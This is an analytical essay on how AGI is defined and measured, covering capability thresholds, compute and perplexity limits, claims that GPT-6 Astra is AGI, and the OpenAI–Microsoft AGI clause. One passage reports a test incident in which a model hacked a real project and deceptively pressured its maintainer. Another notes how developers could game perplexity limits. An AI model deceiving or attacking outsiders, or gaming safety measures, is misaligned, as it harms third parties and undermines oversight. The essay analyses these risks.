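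The distinction between capability and power is also less clear for some abilities than for others. A system that is good at hacking or persuasion could use those skills to get access that nobody meant to give it. The distinction is still useful because restricting access is often easier than making a model less capable. But a company can't assume it controls how much power a system has unless it has checked what the system could do to get more.

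### Recognising AGI afterwards

Narayanan and Kapoor end their argument by explaining why there are so many definitions of AGI. They say people care about AGI because of its expected effects but have to define it by a system's properties, which are only loosely linked to those effects. Whether a model transforms the economy depends on what people do with it after its release, so anyone who defines AGI as a system with transformative effects can apply the word only in retrospect.

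Human level can still be a meaningful concept even if people can recognise it only in retrospect. It can be worth planning for, but they can't use it to decide when to act. The committee that dates American recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun a year earlier. The recession was still real, and it made sense to prepare for recessions before anyone could date that one. But a central bank that waited for the announcement before cutting interest rates would have been a year late.

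### Vague and arbitrary lines

AGI might mark a real difference even without a precise definition. Geoffrey Irving, who has led research at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, compares reaching AGI to driving to the Bay Area. People disagree about where the Bay Area begins, but someone driving there from Chicago can tell they are getting closer, and will have no doubt once they are in the middle of San Francisco. Similarly, people who disagree about whether a 2026 model is AGI can agree that 2019 models were not, and that a system able to run a hospital or a physics department by itself would be.

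The comparison works better for planning a journey than for writing a rule. If drivers had to pay a toll to enter the Bay Area, someone would have to draw its border, and people who wanted to avoid the toll would argue about where it went. A safety rule that takes effect at AGI would likewise require someone to define AGI, and the companies bound by the rule would have the most to gain from disputing the definition.

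Official language is making levels of AI even harder to tell apart. In September 2026, an executive order told US federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence", so an agency can now use the term for a program that sorts its mail. The legal definition of AI stayed the same, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

Goertzel objects to where the line is drawn, not to its clarity, when he calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Musser explains that the pioneers of AGI saw no reason to think that humans are the pinnacle of intelligence. The human level probably is arbitrary on a scale of possible minds. But people check the work of AI systems, compete with them for jobs and guard the computers they might attack, so it still matters whether a system is better than people at those particular tasks.

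*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* argues that AGI is also a bad goal for researchers, for reasons that partly apply to managing risk. The paper describes an "illusion of consensus", in which researchers think they agree about what they are trying to build because they all use the same word, and so never have the debate they need about it. It also describes a "generality debt", which builds up when developers rely on a system's flexibility to postpone deciding what it is for. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, which a product advertised for every purpose doesn't have. The paper recommends that researchers pursue many specific goals and give more people a say in choosing them.

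Better definitions might fix some of this, as the paper admits, but it argues that words like "intelligence" and "general" have cultural associations that would encourage hype however carefully researchers defined them. It also concedes in a footnote that a shared goal can be crucial when people have to act together, as with climate change. Managing AI risk may be another such case. The 2°C limit on global warming is somewhat arbitrary, since there is no sharp jump in danger between 1.9°C and 2.1°C, but it has helped governments coordinate. They can do so because anyone who measures the temperature gets roughly the same answer, while no test of AGI yet produces that kind of agreement.

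### Whether general intelligence exists

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and leading AI researcher who was then leaving Meta, went further in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence makes no sense, because people use it to mean human-level intelligence and human intelligence is highly specialised. He argued that people seem general to themselves only because they don't notice the problems they can't solve. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they don't have enough memory to search through many possible moves.

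Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would be best at every possible problem, which no finite system can be. Hassabis accepted that any real system must specialise somewhat in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that the brain is general in another sense, because with enough time, memory and data, a system built like it could learn anything a computer can compute. People may be poor at chess, but they invented it, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

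Most of this disagreement is about how to use the word "general". LeCun is describing how well people do on particular problems, while Hassabis is describing what they could learn in principle. We can't infer much about risk from either claim. If LeCun is right, "human level" is a collection of separate levels, and a system could reach the dangerous ones before the others. If Hassabis is right, some systems can eventually learn almost anything, but the danger depends on what they can learn in a week or a year with existing computers.

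LeCun also argued that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate. This point bears more directly on risk. It concerns what AI systems will try to do, and it would apply equally to systems above and below human level. In a later paper, LeCun and others proposed replacing AGI with a new concept, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*.

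### Planning for a level of ability

Google DeepMind uses a level of AGI in its safety planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) covers how to prevent severe harm from systems up to "Exceptional AGI", which is Level 4 on the grid described earlier, the 99th percentile of skilled adults. It leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later work.

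Shah and colleagues use Exceptional AGI to decide which problems their methods have to solve, much as engineers might design a sea wall for the worst flood expected in a century. That choice of flood is somewhat arbitrary, but it tells the engineers how high to build, and they start work before the flood comes. One of the problems is supervising a system that is better than its supervisors, for which Shah and colleagues plan to use AI to help people check AI. They also warn that automating what people can already do, at much greater scale and speed, could produce results beyond anything people achieve.

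Shah and colleagues' plan depends on an assumption they call approximate continuity, which is that abilities won't make large jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Developers can then test their methods on each generation of models and fix what goes wrong. If a company went in one step from a chatbot to a system that made all human work obsolete, Shah and colleagues think they would very likely have missed some major problem. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect no sudden jump, but they conclude that human level doesn't matter, while Shah and colleagues think gradual progress makes it possible to prepare for it.

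Continuous progress does not guarantee much time, however. Shah and colleagues assume only that progress is smooth relative to the effort put into it, and they consider it plausible that automated research will make that effort grow very fast. Developers could then pass through every intermediate stage but have only a few weeks to learn from each. They propose using AI to speed up safety research too, but say it is hard to predict whether that research would keep pace in the long run.

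### Harm from systems below human level

Two cases from 2026 suggest that an AI system can pose serious risks without matching people at everything. In July, the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model attacked a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. When the institute repeated the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

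The testers had given the model internet access and turned off the safeguards against hacking, so the case supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that people decide how much power a system has. But nobody had decided to let it deceive a stranger. To do that, the model needed some breadth, because it combined programming with social pressure, which a narrow program for finding software faults could not have done. It didn't need to be good at nursing, plumbing or even most office work. The danger came from a combination of a few strong skills, which is a much lower threshold than human level across the board.

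The other case is persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to charity. A fraudster would find the same ability useful. So AI had passed expert human level at a skill that matters for elections and scams while it still fell short of people at many ordinary tasks.

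A superhuman score in a study is a reason to look for real-world harm, but it doesn't show how much there will be, because that depends on the circumstances. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot covertly argue against people's views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point over eight weeks, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points.

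### Capability thresholds

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has suggested that people stop asking whether a machine is intelligent and ask "what exactly does the machine do?", according to The Irish Times' *Not even generative AI's developers fully understand how their models work*. AI companies' safety policies already do something like this with capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a system has a specific ability, such as helping someone to make a weapon.

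Shah and colleagues describe how this works for misuse at Google DeepMind. Staff work out how an attacker could use a model to cause severe harm and which abilities the attacker would need from it. They then write tasks that require those abilities and decide what score would show that misuse had become possible. If a model scores below that threshold, the company can argue that it could not cause the harm. Otherwise, the company adds protections, such as monitoring users and limiting who has access, and a team of testers tries to get past them. The company can also forecast when a model will reach the threshold and prepare the protections in advance.

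This is a clear improvement on waiting for AGI, because each threshold is tied to a particular harm and a particular response. But test scores are an imperfect measure of real-world danger. They can understate it, because an attacker may work harder than the testers did and get more out of the model. They can also overstate it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, some of them with help from AI. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Models have improved since, so the result may not hold for those of late 2026, but it shows why a company can't judge the danger from a written exam alone.

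Thresholds also cover only dangers that someone has thought of and can test for in a single model. Shah and colleagues leave gradual disempowerment out of their plan because no developer can fix it by changing one system. They also point out that dangerous abilities might one day come from combining several easily copied components, in which case an attacker could rebuild the combined system without its protections.

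### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

The hardest threshold to measure may be the one that matters most for the intelligence explosion. Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in September of that year and has revised it often, with three new versions taking effect between late April and early July 2026. Zinner explains that a model can meet the policy's threshold for automated research by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. This is a human-level threshold, but it covers one company's research jobs rather than all mental work.

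Anthropic can also meet the threshold if its models are improving twice as fast as they otherwise would, making two years' normal progress in one. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The company need only "observe or expect" this.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The company explained that it was judging by how fast its work was advancing in general and by what it expected later models to do, not by anything its existing models had shown. The day before, it had published an assessment that concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the assessment was about a single model and the statement to investors was about where the company's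 research is heading.

Counting expected progress makes sense because test scores show that models are improving faster only after the research that produced those models is finished. In an October filing, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In another filing a week later, the company added that this had already occurred.

Outside experts have also found it hard to tell whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, while most of the relevant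 researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. Such estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from the threshold of 2. The policy also requires a judgement about how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe.

When a threshold relies on expectations, outsiders can't check the forecasts behind it unless they can see them. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and it redacted forecasts from METR's assessment. The consequences of meeting the threshold are also unclear. The policy includes plans for recording critical development work and improving security, but Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications". The policy also lists stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following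 them on its own.

### Observable triggers

Governments can't rely on thresholds that companies write and judge for themselves. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments choose in advance observable events that would make them reconsider their plans, such as an AI system completing several-week software projects without help, or AI automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, officials who had assumed that AGI was far away would have to revisit that assumption. The review also recommends matching the evidence to the decision, for example by basing safety measures on what models can do and employment policy on what is happening to jobs.

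These triggers are easier to recognise than AGI, but people could still disagree about whether one has been met. "Half of AI research" could mean half of the tasks or half of the hours, and as the earlier table showed, automating half of the hours would at most double the speed of research. Only the companies have the data, and Sarma and colleagues note that they may be reluctant to share it. Public tests are not a reliable alternative, because models often reach top scores on the leading ones within two years. A trigger for reconsidering a plan is also useful only if the officials have another plan ready.

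### Computing power

Lawmakers have mostly set thresholds by the amount of computation used in training, which is easier to measure than human-level intelligence. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as an addition). California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26. Developers can estimate this figure before they start training, so they know which rules will apply, and the figure doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence.

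But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, if a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, an equally capable model would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. It would fall below California's threshold almost at once and below the European one after about 15 months, though it would be just as dangerous.

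In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some of the most capable models in the world. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that the figure covers every stage of training, and worries that it undermines proposed international agreements that would monitor only the largest computing clusters. A commenter on the same page notes that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more. California's threshold of 10^26 operations may therefore still cover those, but it misses models that would have led the field a few months earlier.

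Lawmakers could keep lowering the line, but the law would then cover more and more harmless models, including some built by universities and small companies. Lawmakers would also have to guess how fast efficiency will improve, and companies treat that as a trade secret.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed measuring what the computing power achieves instead. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its "perplexity" measures how badly it does so. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, which falls to 3 if the chance improves to one in three. Pachocki suggests that companies agree on limits based partly on this number, and promise not to go below each limit until they can better understand and monitor their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of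 Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one such measure, and quotes a METR employee who thinks it is much better than computing power alone because it accounts for efficiency.

But perplexity doesn't measure what models gain in the later stage of training, when they learn to solve scientific problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A company could stop at the agreed limit and keep making its model more capable by other means. Nobody knows which perplexity corresponds to which dangerous ability, either. Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such limits as one measure among several, but they note that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. That model would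 fail to predict any Z in the test, and its bad perplexity would make it look safer than it is.

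## Has the line already been crossed, and who could say so?

Some people think AI has already reached human level, and if it has, that threshold is of little use as a warning sign. In February 2026, four academics made this case in the journal Nature. Their paper, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), answers the question in its subtitle: "The evidence is clear".

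### The case that AGI is already here

Chen and colleagues use a common informal definition, under which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Such a system must perform well across a broad range of fields, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning. It can make mistakes and have gaps, as every person does, and it can work differently from a human brain. It doesn't have to exceed human ability, which would be superintelligence. They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary but think people can recognise clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

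Their argument is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting whichever hypothesis would best account for the evidence. A doctor who diagnoses measles from a fever and a rash is reasoning this way. The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can look inside another person's head to check that they understand something. People infer intelligence from what others say and do.
2. No single test is decisive, but the evidence builds up as someone handles harder and more varied problems.
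3. It is only fair to apply the same standard to machines.
4. Leading language models handle problems at least as hard and varied as the ones that convince us about other people, so the best explanation is that they have general intelligence too.

Johnson, describing the article for the University of California, explains that Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest, the Turing test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues say that the best models had reached the lower two tiers by early 2026, and that hardly any human reaches the third. The evidence for the lowest tier is strong. In a March 2025 study, judges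 identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the real people.

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections, some more convincingly than others. One objection is that children learn a concept from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of text. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to become good is as good as one who took a single year. That is true of chess, but an employer filling a new kind of job cares how quickly the applicants will learn it. Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks intelligence consists of efficient learning. The chess example shows that a slow learner can end up with a skill, but not how well a model would pick up a skill missing from its training.

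Another objection is that intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues point to Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet call it "an anthropocentric bias" to count the tasks that involve moving around. This tension matters little if AGI covers only mental work, as it does in most current definitions.

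Critics also say that language models lack autonomy, because they act only when someone gives them a task. Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which would count as intelligent if it answered every question correctly, even if it never spoke first. Will Conner replied that general intelligence may require forming new goals as circumstances change, which an oracle never has to do. The difference matters for risk whoever is right about the definition of intelligence, because an oracle does harm only when somebody misuses or misunderstands its answers, while a system that pursues goals can do harm that nobody asked for.

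### Whether behaviour is enough

Most of the published replies dispute that behaviour can settle the question. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as comparable black boxes and judge both by their outputs. Nobody fully understands how human minds work, so we have no alternative to intelligence as an explanation for what people do. But engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this already explains the models' behaviour, which leaves nothing for intelligence to explain. On this view, to establish AGI, someone would have to show that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for what it does.

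No computer program could pass that test, because everything a program does follows from its mechanism. People might fail it too if neuroscience were complete, but explaining how neurons produce a proof would not show that mathematicians lack intelligence. "Predicting the next word" also describes what engineers trained the model to do, and we can infer little from it about what the model had to learn. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature article, says of language models that "we do not understand why we were successful".

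The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better version of the objection on Daily Nous, using a gigantic table that lists every possible message and a good reply to each. A machine that looked up its replies in the table would converse perfectly but have no intelligence. The table could never exist, because there are about 10^1431 possible messages of 1,000 characters, even with only 26 letters and a space, and only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin thinks the size is irrelevant, because the example shows that good outputs don't guarantee intelligence.

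That refutes anyone who defines intelligence as good output, and Chen and colleagues start from a definition of that kind. But it is a weaker objection to inferring intelligence as the best explanation of the output. Doctors still diagnose measles from a rash even though a make-up artist could have painted it on. Maudlin's other point applies to the inference itself. A shopper can normally tell fruit by glancing at it, but should look harder after learning that the shop also sells wax fruit. In the same way, we should want more evidence from a machine that engineers trained to write like a person than from a person who writes the same thing. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, goes further and calls it circular to build a system with the same tests that people then use to judge it. Testers can partly avoid this circularity by setting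 problems that nobody had solved when the engineers trained the model.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues mistake high test scores for the flexibility and reliability that AGI originally meant. Their most interesting evidence is a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The two groups often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers, even when the material they were given was explicitly uncertain. Comparing only the final verdicts would have hidden this difference, which matters to anyone who relies on the answers.

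Later results have weakened some of their other evidence. They discount the mathematical problems that AI had solved by early 2026 because some were obscure and the solutions mostly recombined existing techniques. But GPT-5.6 Sol later proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known and long-standing problem about networks, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions. In September OpenAI announced that a stronger internal model had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Their evidence also includes an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in ten years. A figure that low could reflect weak systems, but it could equally reflect slow adoption by companies.

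Much of this dispute is about what the question means. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply on a philosophy blog, describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities", so that AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. It also points out that Chen and colleagues slide from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of superintelligence or the robots in Star Wars. Chen and colleagues' conclusion is more modest than it sounds. If they are right, AGI arrived some time before February 2026 and most people didn't notice, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted. Anyone who accepts the argument has to look for the danger in something other than AGI's arrival.

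### What Brockman and Huang claimed

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that when people look back and ask when someone created AGI, "I think it might be about this model", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Brockman thought Astra's ability to operate a computer was particularly important. A few days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, so neither man is a neutral judge. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, was confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra can't.

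The AGI Society, which runs the yearly AGI conference, responded by comparing Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test for AGI is generally accepted. The tests it lists include the Turing test, Wozniak's coffee test, and the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson's employment test of whether machines can do the jobs people are paid for. It also lists ten tasks chosen by Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of language models, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage would treat success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality.

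The comparison included many impressive scores and several gaps. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. Nobody had directly tested Astra on some other abilities. For the Turing test, the AGI Society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models.

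The Navier–Stokes proof raises another difficulty, because two systems produced it. OpenAI's internal model found the proof, and Astra then turned it into a form that a computer could check. The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what several have done together. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) goes further, objecting that there is no natural boundary around "an LLM". On this view, the line between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or between two people's conversations with the same model, is a product of branding. That seems too strong, since researchers can tell one trained model from another. But anyone who asks whether "it" has reached human level needs to specify whether they mean the model alone, the model with its tools and memory, or everything the company has built.

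### Judging one model by several definitions

The choice made a large difference to Astra's best-known score. ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of Chollet's puzzles, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to try things, work out the rules and the goal from what happens, and plan a way to win. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by the foundation that runs the test, gives Astra two scores, which differ in how much the model could remember as it played:

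- With the standard harness (the program that connects the model to the game), Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 62.7%.
- With a "provider adapter", OpenAI's system also preserved Astra's reasoning from one request to the next and condensed the record when it grew long. Astra scored 99.9%.

A person playing under the standard conditions would repeatedly forget their train of thought and have only a notebook to go by. The 62.7% is fairer for comparing models from different companies, because the harness treats them all alike. The 99.9% is a better guide to what Astra can do in a product that keeps its reasoning, and arguably a fairer comparison with people, who don't lose their thoughts between moves. Memory mattered more than extra thinking. With the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, but with the adapter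 it scored above 98% at both. OpenAI had similarly found in July that the same two changes tripled GPT-5.6's score. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% figure in its opening paragraph. Constantin (2026) objected to this in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, and also reported that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch. The objection is fair as a complaint about advertising, but Astra still had to work out the games, because the adapter only preserves reasoning the model has produced.

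ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra did well on efficiency, needing fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels, but only in one kind of game, and the definition covers every skill. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus, who has often dismissed progress in language models, called the result "great and impressive" but expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

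*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests something closer to that. It gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent matched that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported new results of about 21% for Astra and 41.3% for Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5.2.

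A system as good as the typical freelancer in the test should do at least as well as that freelancer about half the time, and so score around 50%. Astra is well short of that, and Fable 5.2 is fairly close. OpenAI's charter sets a stricter standard, because it requires AI to outperform people at most valuable work, not just equal them. On this evidence, Astra fails OpenAI's own definition of AGI, even though the company's president thinks it is AGI, and a competitor's model comes closer to meeting it. The index covers only freelance projects that people can do remotely, so it can't settle the matter alone. OpenAI has its own test of professional tasks, GDPval, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that the company reported no GDPval result for Astra.

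A model can be brilliant at mathematics and fail at ordinary projects partly because small errors add up. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) asked 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every slightly different version of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A model that gets each step of a job right 97% of the time, and never corrects its mistakes, will complete a 50-step job without an error only about 22% of the time. Kelly and colleagues argue that most tests measure a model's best performance and hide its worst, which matters more to someone who wants to leave a system unsupervised.

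The scoring scheme that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in October 2025 also exposes weak spots. Each of its ten areas counts for a tenth of the total, and a system needs 100% to qualify as AGI. GPT-5, the newest model in their paper, scored 57% despite a zero for storing long-term memories. Astra came out eleven months after the paper, so GPT-5's score is a poor guide to Astra's. But a model with the same memory gap could score at most 90%. Keeping its reasoning during a game, as Astra did with the adapter, doesn't fill that gap, because the scheme tests whether a system can remember what it learned in earlier sessions.

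| Definition of AGI | Evidence | Does Astra qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Broad ability at expert level (Chen and colleagues) | They thought the models of early 2026 already qualified | Yes |
| Passing for a person in conversation (Turing) | GPT-4.5 did so in 2025 | Almost certainly |
| At least as good as the median skilled adult at most mental tasks (Level 2 of the DeepMind grid) | Excellent at mathematics, but about 21% on freelance projects | Arguable |
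| Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do (ARC Prize) | Very efficient, but in one kind of game | Not shown |
| As capable as a well-educated adult in all ten areas (Hendrycks and colleagues) | GPT-5 scored 57% | Not shown |
| Outperforming people at most valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | About 21% on freelance projects | No |
| Literally understanding things (Searle) | There is no accepted test | Nobody can tell |

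Astra qualifies as AGI under definitions based on how well a system can perform across many fields. It falls short or remains unproven under definitions that require a system to be able to learn anything, have no serious gaps or do a job unsupervised. Brockman's claim is reasonable in Chen and colleagues' sense of AGI. But most readers would take "the AGI era" to mean that machines can now do most people's work, and Astra can't. The gap is closing quickly, though. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026, which makes the index much weaker evidence that AGI is far away.

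### The contract that depended on AGI

For almost seven years, a great deal of money depended on someone deciding whether AGI had arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through the companies' own announcements. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. The clause was meant to stop a single company from owning something that OpenAI had promised would benefit all of humanity.

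OpenAI's charter already defined AGI, but "most economically valuable work" is hard to use in a contract. OpenAI also said that its own board would decide when it had reached AGI. Declaring AGI would free OpenAI from its obligations to Microsoft, so OpenAI had a reason to declare it and Microsoft had a reason to object.

The companies tried to settle this with a number in a private agreement, which The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024. Under the agreement, made the year before, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Accountants can measure profits, but profits have little to do with general intelligence. Apple makes roughly that much in a year, mostly by selling phones, while a company that gave away a system better than people at everything might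 make nothing. The wording also left room for argument, because a system can have the "ability" to generate $100 billion long before it does so, and someone would still have had to forecast its profits.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until the panel did so. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified the claim or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. This dealt with the conflict of interest, but the experts would still have needed a standard to apply. Readers of the blog Leiter Reports, many of them philosophers, disagreed when asked whether language models had human-level intelligence. The first to reply said the models had had it for more than two years, and the second said "No,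 of course not." If the panel came from a field that divided, whoever chose its members could have decided the result.

The panel arrangement lasted about six months. On 27 April 2026 the companies announced new terms in a post that doesn't mention AGI. Under these terms, OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed cap (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft will keep a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it will no longer be exclusive. The immediate reason seems to have been commercial. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon, and Microsoft worried that this would break their existing contract. Once the companies wanted certainty, they replaced an event that somebody had to declare with dates and a cap, though the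 difficulty of defining AGI may not have been their reason for dropping the clause.

Brockman welcomed the AGI era a little over four months later. Under the old terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have sent the question to the panel and put Microsoft's exclusive rights at risk, so OpenAI's lawyers would presumably have wanted to review the speech first. With the clause gone, the company could get publicity from the claim without having to prove it.

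If a safety rule took effect at AGI, a company would gain from denying that it had reached it, the reverse of OpenAI's incentive under the contract. An independent panel would help only if its members agreed on what to measure. The committee that dates American recessions works because its economists have no stake in the answer and look at the same figures for jobs, income and output. A panel judging Astra would first have had to choose between three figures, 62.7%, 99.9% and 21%.

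## Does anyone know how to build it?

Under the loosest definitions, AGI already exists, so its makers evidently knew how to build it. Stricter definitions require a system that can do, or at least learn to do, nearly all the mental work people do, and nobody has built one yet. Critics often say no one knows how to build such a system. Many of them conclude that AGI must be far off, and some that it is nothing to worry about.

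### Four meanings of "no one knows how"

The claim can mean at least four things:

- Nobody has a theory of intelligence that explains why some systems are intelligent and others aren't, as physics explains why some bridges stand and others fall.
- Nobody has a complete design, meaning a plan that lists the parts of an AGI and how to make each of them.
- Known methods will never be enough, however much computing power and data companies put into them, so someone has to discover something new.
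- Nobody can tell in advance whether known methods will be enough.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. Bakers had reliable recipes for bread thousands of years before Louis Pasteur showed that living yeast causes fermentation, so people can have a complete design without a theory. A method can also be good enough before anyone has a complete design for what it will produce. OpenAI's engineers trained GPT-4 on a huge amount of text, and it learned to translate French and correct computer code without anyone designing a part for either task. And people can sometimes tell in advance that known methods will fail. For example, engineers can calculate that the crew of a chemical rocket would die of old age before reaching another star.

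The last two claims are hard to reconcile, because if nobody can tell whether known methods will be enough, nobody can know that they won't be. Critics who are sure that language models won't lead to human-level general intelligence have to explain how they know, just as optimists have to explain why scaling will work.

Few researchers dispute that there is no theory of intelligence and no complete design for AGI. Most of the argument is about whether known methods are enough to build it. In Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026), Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Oxford, called what AI still needs "the trillion-dollar question" and said researchers "fundamentally disagree" about the answer.

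### Reasons to think something is missing

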